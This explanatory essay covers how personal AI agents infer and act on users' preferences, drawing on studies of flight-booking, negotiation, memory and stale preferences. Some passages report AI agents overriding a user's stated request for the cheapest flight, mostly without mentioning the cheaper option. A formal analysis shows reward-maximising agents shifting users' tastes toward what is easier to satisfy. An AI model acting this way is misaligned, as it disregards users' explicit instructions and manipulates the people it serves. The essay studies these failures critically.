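Agents often miss unstated requirements even when they could find them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests that looked simple but had hidden requirements, such as an accessibility need or a privacy boundary. The models could discover these by exploring a simulated environment, but the best one passed only 48.3 percent of the scenarios.

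People also withhold information deliberately. The traveller may not want anyone to know the most she would pay for a ticket, and if the agent asks, she can decline to answer or give a lower figure.

### Why more bookings don't help

Suppose the traveller's *w* is $100, so flight B is worth $900 more to her than flight A. B costs $1,300, which is over her employer's limit, so she books A on all five work trips where she faces this choice. If the agent doesn't know about the limit and reasons as before, with equal priors and a sensitivity of 0.01 per dollar, it ends up more than 99.9 percent sure that she values an hour at $10.

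The agent has, in effect, misjudged which flights she could choose from. Because the same limit determines every booking, each new receipt makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer, whereas random slips would tend to cancel out over many bookings.

The mistake does no harm on work trips, where she has to take A anyway. But when she pays for a holiday herself, the agent buys A again, and she loses the equivalent of $900.

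A different kind of booking could reveal the mistake. If a 26-hour flight cost $1,150, she would take it, and the agent would have to raise its estimate of how much she values an hour. The agent might then raise the estimate too far, since even someone who values an hour at $10 may choose the faster flight when her employer pays. One sentence from the travel policy would explain all of these bookings.

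An agent can also allow for limits that it can't see. Suppose it starts with a 20 percent chance of such a limit, whatever her *w*. Under the limit, every traveller books A, so the bookings contain no information about how she values her time. After the same five bookings, this agent assigns probabilities of about 59, 21 and 21 percent to the values $10, $40 and $100. The average is about $35, above the $25 at which B becomes the better choice, so it would buy B for her holiday. This result depends on the 20 percent, which is made up. If the agent started with 5 percent instead, the average would be about $20 and it would buy A.

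### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees in San Francisco, and published the results in April 2026. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each participant had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

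The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met to exchange the goods. They rated the fairness of individual deals at around the midpoint of a seven-point scale, where either end meant a deal was unfair to one side. Forty-six percent said they would pay for a similar service.

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but most people value a second identical snowboard much less than the first. More evidence that he liked snowboarding would only have made the purchase look better. If the agent had checked with him, he could have prevented the purchase in a few seconds.

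Anthropic also ran a comparison that the participants didn't know about, using four parallel versions of the market. Only one version led to real exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, represented everyone in that version and one other. In the remaining two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The median price in the experiment was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices or the chance of a sale. Anthropic notes some tension between this result and the car-negotiation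 experiment by Imas and colleagues, where the prompts mattered a great deal.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 put their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, though with so few people the survey could also have missed a moderate difference. These participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. Someone using an agent in ordinary life would see only one result and have even less reason to complain, so the agent couldn't learn of its failure from her feedback.

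The participants were AI company employees who volunteered to trade with their colleagues, so their enthusiasm is a poor guide to how the public would react. The price differences are better evidence because Anthropic randomly assigned the models in the mixed markets.

### Averaging over what the agent can't see

An agent that can't see why a person's choices vary might learn only what she chooses most often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the consequences, using the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data the system learns from.

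In one hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Hidden context can also mislead an agent about a single person. Suppose the traveller flies alone on four trips out of five, and on those trips flight A is worth $50 more to her than flight B. On the fifth trip she brings her small child, and B is worth $600 more. The agent can't see who is travelling, only that she chooses A 80 percent of the time, so it ranks A first. On average, though, B is worth $80 more to her per trip (0.2 × $600 − 0.8 × $50).

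Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is how standard preference learning behaves in general. Given enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. For option *a* among *n* options,

BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ_b P(*a* is preferred to *b*),

where the probability is an average over the hidden context. An option gets a high count by winning often, and the size of each win makes no difference.

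Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve the problem. If B were worth only $100 more on the trips with her child, A would be better on average by $20, but the traveller would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no fixed method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fitting accurate numerical values for each option would recover the average ranking, but few travellers could report such values for a flight. A ranking learned from comparisons is usually correct when the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every option.

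Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of possible values for each option instead of a single number. If choices about an option vary in ways that its visible features don't explain, its range becomes wide. They summarise the effect across all options as

*r*² = variance of the options' average values / (that variance + average variance within an option's range).

A value near 1 means that the visible features explain almost all the variation, and a lower value suggests that something is missing.

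One test of the method used comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the data given to the model didn't show which standard applied to which pair. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, but their *r*² values differ so much that a single value means little without another to compare it with.

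A wide range can also make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25 percent of the time. When the new models ranked answers by the bottom of their ranges, this fell to 20 percent for one version and 13 percent for the other. Their accuracy at judging helpfulness was about two points lower than the standard model's. A travel agent using this method might learn that flight A is sometimes a bad choice for the traveller, but not that the reason is her child.

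### How well relatives guess

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient can't communicate, and they often ask a relative (a "surrogate") what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

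The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's preferences makes surrogates more accurate. A 1994 study of 50 pairs, which the review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* summarises, found that surrogates who had discussed them were significantly more accurate. But according to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, earlier research suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. That would make them more confident but no more accurate, like the agent that has seen five receipts for flight A.

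Surrogates can also score well without knowing much about the individual. Another paper titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, this one on hypothetical strokes, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a drug that dissolves clots. Surrogates were right 96 percent of the time, largely because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Five patients would have refused it, and four of their surrogates guessed wrong. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates were right about 77 percent of the time, but that was barely better than chance once the researchers adjusted for how common each answer was.

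*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that ignores who the patient is. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. On the same scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 percent. Both figures are above surrogates' overall accuracy of 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier than the ones left out.

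Relatives may have known the patient for decades, but they have mostly seen daily life, which reveals little about whether the patient would want a ventilator. They also find it hard to set aside their own wishes, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*.

Machine learning has done slightly better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right about 71 percent of the time, and even a model that used only demographic data was more accurate than the person's partner.

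Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on data about an individual patient to predict that patient's preferences, though they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They acknowledge that these predictions are hard to check. A patient who can't communicate can't confirm them, and one who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. Funer and Hempeler (2026) call for more investment in digital tools that help people record their wishes while they still can, which would leave less to predict.

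These percentages come from yes-or-no questions about situations most people have never faced, so they don't apply to flights or snowboards. They suggest that an agent should be tested against a guess based on what most people want, because even close relatives may not be more accurate than that guess.

### What an agent gives away

The traveller could prevent many of these mistakes by telling her agent more about herself, but sellers might then learn what she tells it. If her *w* is $100 and the only alternative is flight A, she would pay up to $2,200 for flight B. An airline that knew this could charge her much more than $1,300.

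Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could work out a buyer's maximum price from the behaviour of the buyer's agent. They wrote six descriptions of headphone shoppers, from a graduate student on a tight budget to a serious audiophile, and assigned each a maximum price between $50 and $500. The buying agent received the description but not the price, and talked to a selling agent for up to four turns. Another model then estimated the buyer's maximum from the conversation.

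On average, the estimate rose by a dollar for every dollar increase in the assigned maximum. It was $88 for the student and $510 for the audiophile. In a comparison group, the buying agent received only a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. In that group, the estimate rose by 21 cents per dollar, from $111 for a $50 budget to $222 for a $500 budget.

Nobody had asked the agents with descriptions to keep the buyer's limit secret, and they revealed it by shopping as that person would. The student's agent hesitated over a $40 difference, while the audiophile's asked technical questions and didn't object to a $400 price. When the researchers removed every reference to the buyer's job, possessions and way of life from the conversations, the estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar.

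Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions in the prompt can't stop the leak, but their evidence is indirect. They edited the conversations afterwards and never told an agent that had a description of its principal to hide that person's attitude to price. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, and the maximum prices were the researchers' guesses about fictional people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recognise the kind of customer another copy of itself is playing, but not how accurately a seller could estimate what a real customer would pay. Three descriptions of a "$300" buyer led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

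An agent's offers can also reveal a number it keeps secret. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000. If the agent makes large concessions early and smaller ones as it nears $3,000, the insurer can guess her limit. Adding randomness to the agent's offers made such guesses 43 to 50 percent less accurate, and 90 percent of negotiations still succeeded.

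For agents that work from a description, Alavi and Nozari suggest turning it into a generic request before the seller's side sees it, varying the description between sessions, or pooling buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to one person. They tested none of these, and each would make the agent's service less personal or less consistent. When airlines publish their fares, the traveller's agent has an easier option: it can request every flight to Washington, as it would for any customer, and apply what it knows about her only when it compares the results. That doesn't work when the agent has to bargain, and an agent that has inferred her wealth from her emails could reveal it even if she never described herself.

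## Preferences that have changed

An agent that knows a great deal about the traveller can still rely on a *stale preference*, an inferred preference that was once right but no longer is. Unlike a private preference, it may have plenty of evidence behind it, but all of that evidence is old.

Suppose the traveller booked slow, cheap flights for years and has just booked a fast, expensive one. Her new choice has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for treating her old bookings differently.

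| What happened | Example | What the agent should do with the old bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Her preference changed | She now values her free time more, on the same income | Stop relying on them |
| Her circumstances changed | Her employer is paying | Keep them for trips she pays for herself |
| She was in a mood | She had slept badly and wanted to get home | Keep relying on them |
| She corrected a mistake | She had never noticed the flight times before | Discard them, since they never showed what she wanted |

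The new booking fits all four. The distinction between the first two is also disputed. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker treated tastes as stable and attributed apparent changes to people's accumulated experience. An agent can often act without settling that dispute, because it mainly needs to know whether the old pattern will return. If she now flies with a small child, it may not return for years.

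### How quickly a record goes out of date

Suppose a preference has a 3 percent chance of changing each month. The probability that a record of it is still right after *n* months is then 0.97ⁿ, which is 0.69 after one year and 0.48 after two.

An agent should discount the record accordingly. Suppose a two-year-old record showed beyond doubt that the traveller valued an hour at $10. If her preference has changed since, the agent returns to giving $10, $40 and $100 equal chances, with an average of $50. Its overall estimate is 0.48 × 10 + 0.52 × 50, or about $31 an hour, which is above the $25 at which the faster flight B becomes the better choice. If the record were less than 16 months old, the agent should still buy flight A.

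Using a constant rate means assuming that a preference is as likely to change in its first month as in its fiftieth. Using the same rate for everything means assuming that a nut allergy is as likely to change as a taste in music. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that she changes her mind and then changes it back.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a more flexible formula, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. It gives a record of age *t* the weight

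exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*κ*),

where *η* sets the time scale and *κ* the shape. If one reads the weight as the probability that the record is still right, a *κ* of 1 is the constant rate. With a *κ* below 1, most changes come early, so a preference that has already lasted is likely to last longer. With a *κ* above 1, preferences wear out. Suppose three versions of the formula all give 0.48 at two years. A five-year-old record then has a 31 percent chance of being right if *κ* is 0.5, 16 percent if it is 1, and 1 percent if it is 2. Data from the first two years might not reveal which version is correct.

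In Lam and colleagues' version, *t* is the time since the agent last retrieved the record, which may be unrelated to when the user last confirmed the preference. An agent that kept acting on a stale preference would therefore keep resetting *t* to zero.

Several of a person's preferences may also change together around an event in their life. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the 470 experiences in the main analysis, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

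That percentage depends heavily on the cutoff, rising to 46 percent if a two-point move counts as a change. Some of the movement may have been unrelated to the events, since people don't rate things identically every fortnight. The analysis left out delayed and cancelled events, which could have served as a comparison. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training.

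### How agents store preferences

One common design keeps old messages and receipts and retrieves those that most resemble the current request. New records don't replace old ones, so outdated preferences remain. When the traveller asks for a flight, a two-year-old message about her favourite budget airline may match the request better than last month's message about her new job, even though the job matters more.

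In another design, a language model reads each batch of new activity and rewrites a short profile of the user. The profile goes stale if the model misses a change, and the rewriting can add errors. Lam and colleagues warn that repeated summarising can gradually distort facts, and that the errors accumulate because each version builds on the last. A mild preference could grow stronger this way, with "took an aisle seat on a long flight" becoming "prefers aisle seats" and then "always book an aisle seat". Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens.

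*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a profile survives rewriting. Each update dropped or rephrased about 14 percent of the lines. With a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), the profile kept the meaning of 83 percent of its content. Doubling the limit raised this to 91 percent but changed the agent's accuracy only modestly.

A third design stores preferences as numbers and averages them over time. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, combine two averages. One covers only the last few observations. The other, *E*, covers the whole history but gives older observations less weight:

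*E*ₜ = *β* *E*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the newest observation and *β* determines how slowly the average moves. The agent acts on a blend of the two.

Suppose the traveller's bookings implied a value of $10 an hour for years, and her next three trips each imply $100. With a *β* of 0.9, the average of the last three trips is $100 and the long-run average is $34. Blending them equally gives $67, a value she has never held. The gap between the two averages is more useful than the blend, and Sun and colleagues propose treating a large gap as a sign that the preference has changed.

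Sun and colleagues' system tracks conversational style, such as how long and how formal the user wants replies to be. It measures length from the assistant's own recent replies, so an assistant that has been brief could infer that its user likes brevity. Sun and colleagues report better answers when they add the method to existing memory systems. But they tested it with questions about the content of long conversations, and the results are weak evidence that the method follows changing preferences.

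### A test with the old preference among the answers

*HorizonBench* directly tests whether a model notices that a user's preferences have changed. For each of 360 simulated users, a program sets the user's preferences and the life events that change them, then generates six months of conversation, averaging about 4,300 turns. The user mentions each event without stating the new preference, although later conversations sometimes reveal it.

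In one example, a restaurant owner recovering from a break-up asks for comforting stories. After several events, including a fire and a national award, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The model has to choose among five replies, including a story, which would have suited her in September, and a three-step plan, which suits her now.

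Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. This removed questions with obvious answers, but it also means that a model can score below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Of the 4,245 remaining questions, 59 percent concern a preference that had changed. These are the scores of some of the 25 models in the main test, as percentages:

| Model | All questions | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
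|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2 | 38.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 23.9 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 15.4 |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 27.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest and GPT-5 mini lowest, at 12.5 percent. Every model did worse on changed preferences, but by only 2.7 points on average, so most of the difficulty has little to do with change.

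The models' wrong answers are also limited evidence that they favor old preferences, because the pattern may partly reflect how OpenAI's o3 writes. Three models, including o3, generated the conversations and questions. If a model spread its errors evenly, a quarter of them would be the old preference. The average was 29 percent, and all 25 models were above a quarter. But the old preference made up 38 percent of errors on o3's material and about 25 percent on the rest, which was more than three-quarters of the benchmark.

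Li and colleagues found clearer evidence in a smaller experiment with two newer models. They used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
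| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Removing irrelevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence that stated the change did. A paraphrase that avoided the key words worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words. Without such a sentence, they had the evidence but failed to infer what it implied. Results were worst with the notes, even though each model was instructed to record any preference that had changed.

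Searching the history by keyword also failed. It found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, slightly less often than picking the same number of turns at random would have.

Li and colleagues tested whether people could infer the new preferences. They showed people the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and a majority of three annotators chose the intended answer on 87 percent of 60 questions. The annotators had an easier task than the models because they knew which event mattered. Real events change preferences less than the events in the test do. By the survey's three-point measure, an agent that assumed that preferences shifted after every event would be wrong more than four times in five.

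### Forgetting too little and too much

Other tests have produced conflicting results about which design copes best. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 56 users who order deliveries, visit local businesses and book travel. Some of a user's preferences appear, disappear or change between tasks, and the agent must infer these changes from conversations and logs of searches, orders and reviews.

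Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, completed 50 percent of tasks when it could read the full history, 45 percent with notes it maintained and 43 percent with retrieved records. The other leading models also did worse with either kind of memory. Some weaker models did better. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, rose from 14 percent with the full history to 23 percent with notes and 21 percent with retrieval. This may be because weaker models make more errors when reading a long history than when relying on a short summary.

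These scores don't measure the effect of stale preferences alone, because an agent can also fail by using a tool badly or ignoring a preference it knows. When Chen and colleagues gave models the user's true preferences, Claude models averaged only 51 percent.

Yin and colleagues also tried a small set of tasks with changing preferences, based on ten user profiles. The agent had to follow the most recent preference that applied. GLM-5 scored 49 percent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38 percent and GPT-5.4 30 percent, compared with 49, 42 and 32 percent in the main test, where preferences stay fixed. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but changing preferences seem to have made an already hard problem only slightly harder.

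In one *PersonaMem-v3* test, rewritten notes worked better than the full history for handling short-term interests that had expired, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. GPT-5.5 scored about 80 percent with notes it had written itself and 73 percent with the full history. It scored 57 percent with Mem0, a commercial system that stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest to the request. Although the facts were dated, GPT-5.5 relied on an expired interest in 51 percent of cases with Mem0, compared with 26 percent with the notes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a retrieved fact can match the topic of a request long after it has stopped being a good guide.

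Most old evidence of a person's preferences may still be good, so an agent that discards all of it to avoid stale preferences may also lose accurate ones. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in social-media histories. In 77 percent, users kept returning to the same category. Interest faded in 13 percent, grew in 8 percent and came in a short burst in 1 percent. An agent that kept only last week's activity would lose much of what it knew about the interests users kept returning to. Infrequent activities require even longer records. If a traveller takes one beach holiday a year, an agent that deletes records after eleven months would plan each holiday with no record of the previous one.

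The 77 percent figure can't be projected over years because the histories cover only 30 days. To protect privacy, the dataset builds each simulated user from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests, which may make interests look steadier than they are. People can also stop clicking on a subject without liking it any less.

### The earlier self and the later self

Even an agent that detected every change in a person's preferences would have to decide whether to act on it. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he does beg, they tie him tighter, and most readers think the crew was right.

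The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she may feel bound to the young man, who can no longer release her from the promise.

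Ulysses' new preference ends with the song, and afterwards he will be glad the crew ignored it, but the nobleman may hold his new view for the rest of his life. He might have lost his ideals through comfort, or learned something about running an estate that he couldn't have known at twenty.

The traveller could put her agent in the crew's position or the wife's. Suppose she tells it in January never to book her another overnight coach, whatever she says later, and in June she asks for one. If she is panicking about a bill and will regret the coach by morning, the agent has reason to hold her to January's rule. If she has changed jobs, has time to spare and has found that she sleeps well on coaches, the rule no longer reflects her preferences.

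An agent has reason to side with the earlier self because people need some way to protect their plans from lapses they can foresee. But the later self has to live with the result and usually knows more. If the agent always sided with the earlier self, people could bind themselves permanently on subjects they didn't yet understand. Always siding with the later self would undo the precautions they took against their own lapses. Asking which decision the person will endorse afterwards helps with brief lapses, but not when they would end up content with whichever decision the agent followed.

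### Agents that change the preferences they serve

A personal agent can help cause the preference changes it has to judge, because what it recommends and books affects what its principal comes to like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem by modelling a person's reward function as part of the state of the world, which the agent's actions can alter. It finds that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an agent for influencing people in ways they may not want.

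For example, suppose a traveller values a walking holiday at 5 and a resort holiday at 1. Left to herself, she would take three walking holidays, which give her 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. If the agent books her into a resort once, she will come to value resorts at 9 and walking at 2. Three resort holidays, each valued by the preferences she has when she sets off, give her 1 + 9 + 9 = 19. An agent that maximises her total satisfaction over the three trips will therefore book resorts and change her tastes.

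Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for judging such an agent. Here is how each applies to the example:

| Standard | How it judges the trips | What the agent books | An objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each trip by her preferences at the time | Resorts | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Every trip by the preferences she ends up with | Resorts | A lasting change justifies itself |
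| Initial reward | Every trip by the preferences she started with | Walking | It ignores anything she learns |
| Natural-shift reward | Each trip by the preferences she would have had without the agent | Walking | Nobody can observe those preferences, and they may also change for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the agent must leave her preferences to develop as they would have without it | Walking | It rules out welcome influence, such as teaching |
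| Myopic reward | Only the next trip | Walking | The agent can't plan ahead, and may still change her by accident |
| Privileged reward | Every trip by one set of preferences that someone has declared authoritative | Depends on the set | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Unanimous improvement | The agent may depart from what would happen without it only if none of her possible selves would object | Walking | One objecting self can block almost any help |

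Six of the eight standards can avoid the resorts in this example, but standards that work here can fail in other cases. Suppose the agent could introduce her to a sport she doesn't expect to enjoy but would later love. The initial standard would forbid it. If she would never have tried the sport on her own, so would the two standards based on what would have happened without the agent. Carroll and colleagues concluded that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious.

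The real-time total also adds the 1 from her first self to the 9s from her later one, as if both used the same scale. Her choices at one time show only how she ranks holidays at that time, not whether she enjoys resorts now more than she used to enjoy walking.

Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some of the incentive. An agent that considers only the next trip has no reason to give up 4 points now for a more easily satisfied customer later. But if the walking holidays had sold out, the same agent would book a resort and change her tastes without planning to. Her later choices and ratings would confirm that she likes resorts, and an agent that kept only recent evidence would have no record that she had ever wanted anything else.

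## When an inference overrides a request

In most of the failures described so far, the agent was wrong about what its principal wanted. An agent can also fail when it is right about a person, if it acts on what it knows about her instead of doing what she asked.

Suppose the agent has correctly learned from years of bookings that the traveller values an hour at $100. She asks for the cheapest flight to Washington, which is flight A, but the agent buys flight B, which costs $300 more and takes twelve hours less. By her usual standards she is $900 better off. But she may be saving for a flat this year, in which case the agent is right about her in general and wrong about this trip. Or she may have no special reason, and might even like flight B better. Then the agent is right about the trip as well, but it has spent $300 that she told it not to spend.

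### What she can afford and what she wants to pay

A trait is something true of a person across many situations, such as being wealthy or impatient. A preference about a task is how the person ranks the outcomes available in it. Wealth determines which flights the traveller could buy, but not how she ranks them. Many people who could easily pay for business class think it's a waste of money.

Richer people pay more on average to save time, so an agent that learns she is wealthy should still raise its estimate of *w*, the value she puts on an hour. Its mistake is to treat her request as just more evidence about *w*.

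Suppose the agent has read her tax return and, before she asks for anything, assigns probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent to a *w* of $10, $40 and $100. Then she asks for the cheapest flight. As before, suppose 80, 40 and 10 percent of travellers with those values would make that request. Bayes' rule gives new probabilities of about 31, 46 and 23 percent. The average *w* is about $45, and flight B is still ahead by about $235. The agent has done the arithmetic correctly, and it buys the more expensive flight.

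The fault is in the model, which has a single *w* for every trip. When she asks for the "cheapest" ticket, the agent can only infer that she is somewhat less willing to pay for speed in general. The model can't represent someone who usually pays for speed but wants this ticket to be cheap. It also leaves out that the money is hers and that she has told the agent how to spend it.

### The same request from rich and poor users

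*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make this mistake. The study used 32 invented users, all called Alex, covering every combination of five two-valued attributes: finances (wealthy or short of money), job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba chose from the same 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and from fixed lists of health insurance plans and doctoral programmes.

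Each user made the same four requests: a flight with no stated preference, the cheapest, the most comfortable, and one under $200. The model could look up the user's attributes or, in other versions, read the user's emails. It then recommended five flights, and the researchers recorded their average price.

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap between wealthy and poor users, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, averaged over all requests. For GPT-5.5 the gaps were $92 and $122. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, flights were on average $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor users. Insurance was $172 more expensive for wealthy users and $14 cheaper for poor users, so the insurance gap came mostly from the models recommending more expensive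 plans to the wealthy.

Priyanshu and colleagues did not study real users or measure how satisfied people would have been, so their results don't show that the models served anyone badly. When a user asks only for a flight, the agent has to choose a price somehow, and a wealthy user may welcome a better seat. The clearest evidence that a model went against a user's wishes comes from requests that stated what the user wanted.

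When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor users. The cheapest flights on the list were the same for everyone, so a model that followed the request would have produced no gap. The $208 difference is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's discussion describes it as the amount by which wealthy users exceeded the cheapest fare. The gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Only Gemini, an older model, therefore seriously overrode the request, while the other two did most of their steering when users hadn't asked for a low price.

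When the models recommended a more expensive flight to a wealthy user who wanted the cheapest, their responses rarely mentioned that a cheaper flight existed or that the models had weighed price against other factors.

When the request was for a flight under $200 instead of the cheapest flight, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit itself accounts for part of the drop, because no flight cost less than $91 and a model that obeyed the limit could not have produced a gap above $109. Priyanshu and colleagues also suggest that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with this user's income, while a $200 limit means the same thing for everyone.

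*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) found a similar effect in an experiment where 16 models decided whether to buy things for a shopper who had set a price ceiling. When the shopper's instructions left the models some freedom, the price made almost no difference as long as it was below the ceiling. When the price was 20 percent above the ceiling, the models made an otherwise suitable purchase in only 0.4 percent of cases.

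### Hiding the sensitive facts

If inferred wealth causes the problem, one remedy is to hide it from the agent. Priyanshu and colleagues blocked one attribute at a time, and separately limited how many of a user's ten emails the model could open. These are the resulting flight-price gaps between wealthy and poor users, in dollars, averaged over the four requests:

| What the model could read | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
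|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 107 | 198 | 177 |
| All except finances | −11 | 4 | 17 |
| All except job | 117 | 224 | 197 |
| Email subject lines only | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Two emails | 68 | 248 | 175 |
| All ten emails | 23 | 59 | 91 |

Blocking the financial attribute nearly eliminated the gap, but the design made that result almost certain. Every wealthy user had a poor counterpart with the same job, health, life events and neighbourhood, so without the financial information the model couldn't tell them apart. The result confirms that the models were reacting to that information, but it doesn't show that hiding a bank balance would protect a real person, because a model could still infer a good deal about her income from her job title and address.

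Blocking the other attributes usually left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month when the model couldn't see the user's job. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect the models then relied more on the financial details they could still see.

An annual tax notice mentioning $847,000 in capital gains served the same purpose as a label such as "wealthy", which the emails did not contain. Two of the ten emails were about money. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two, it chose those two in 97 percent of trials, and its gap was almost twice as large as when it could read everything. Limiting an agent's access can therefore widen the gap if the agent picks what to read.

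A model can also look at someone's finances without acting on them. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87 percent of trials but had a flight gap of only $13. The experiment doesn't explain why, and a small model may have failed to connect the finances to the choice of flight. Still, the result means it is at least possible to restrict what an agent does with a fact. For a personal agent, that is more useful than hiding the fact, because the traveller may want the agent to know her income when it helps with her taxes.

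### Preferences applied where they don't belong

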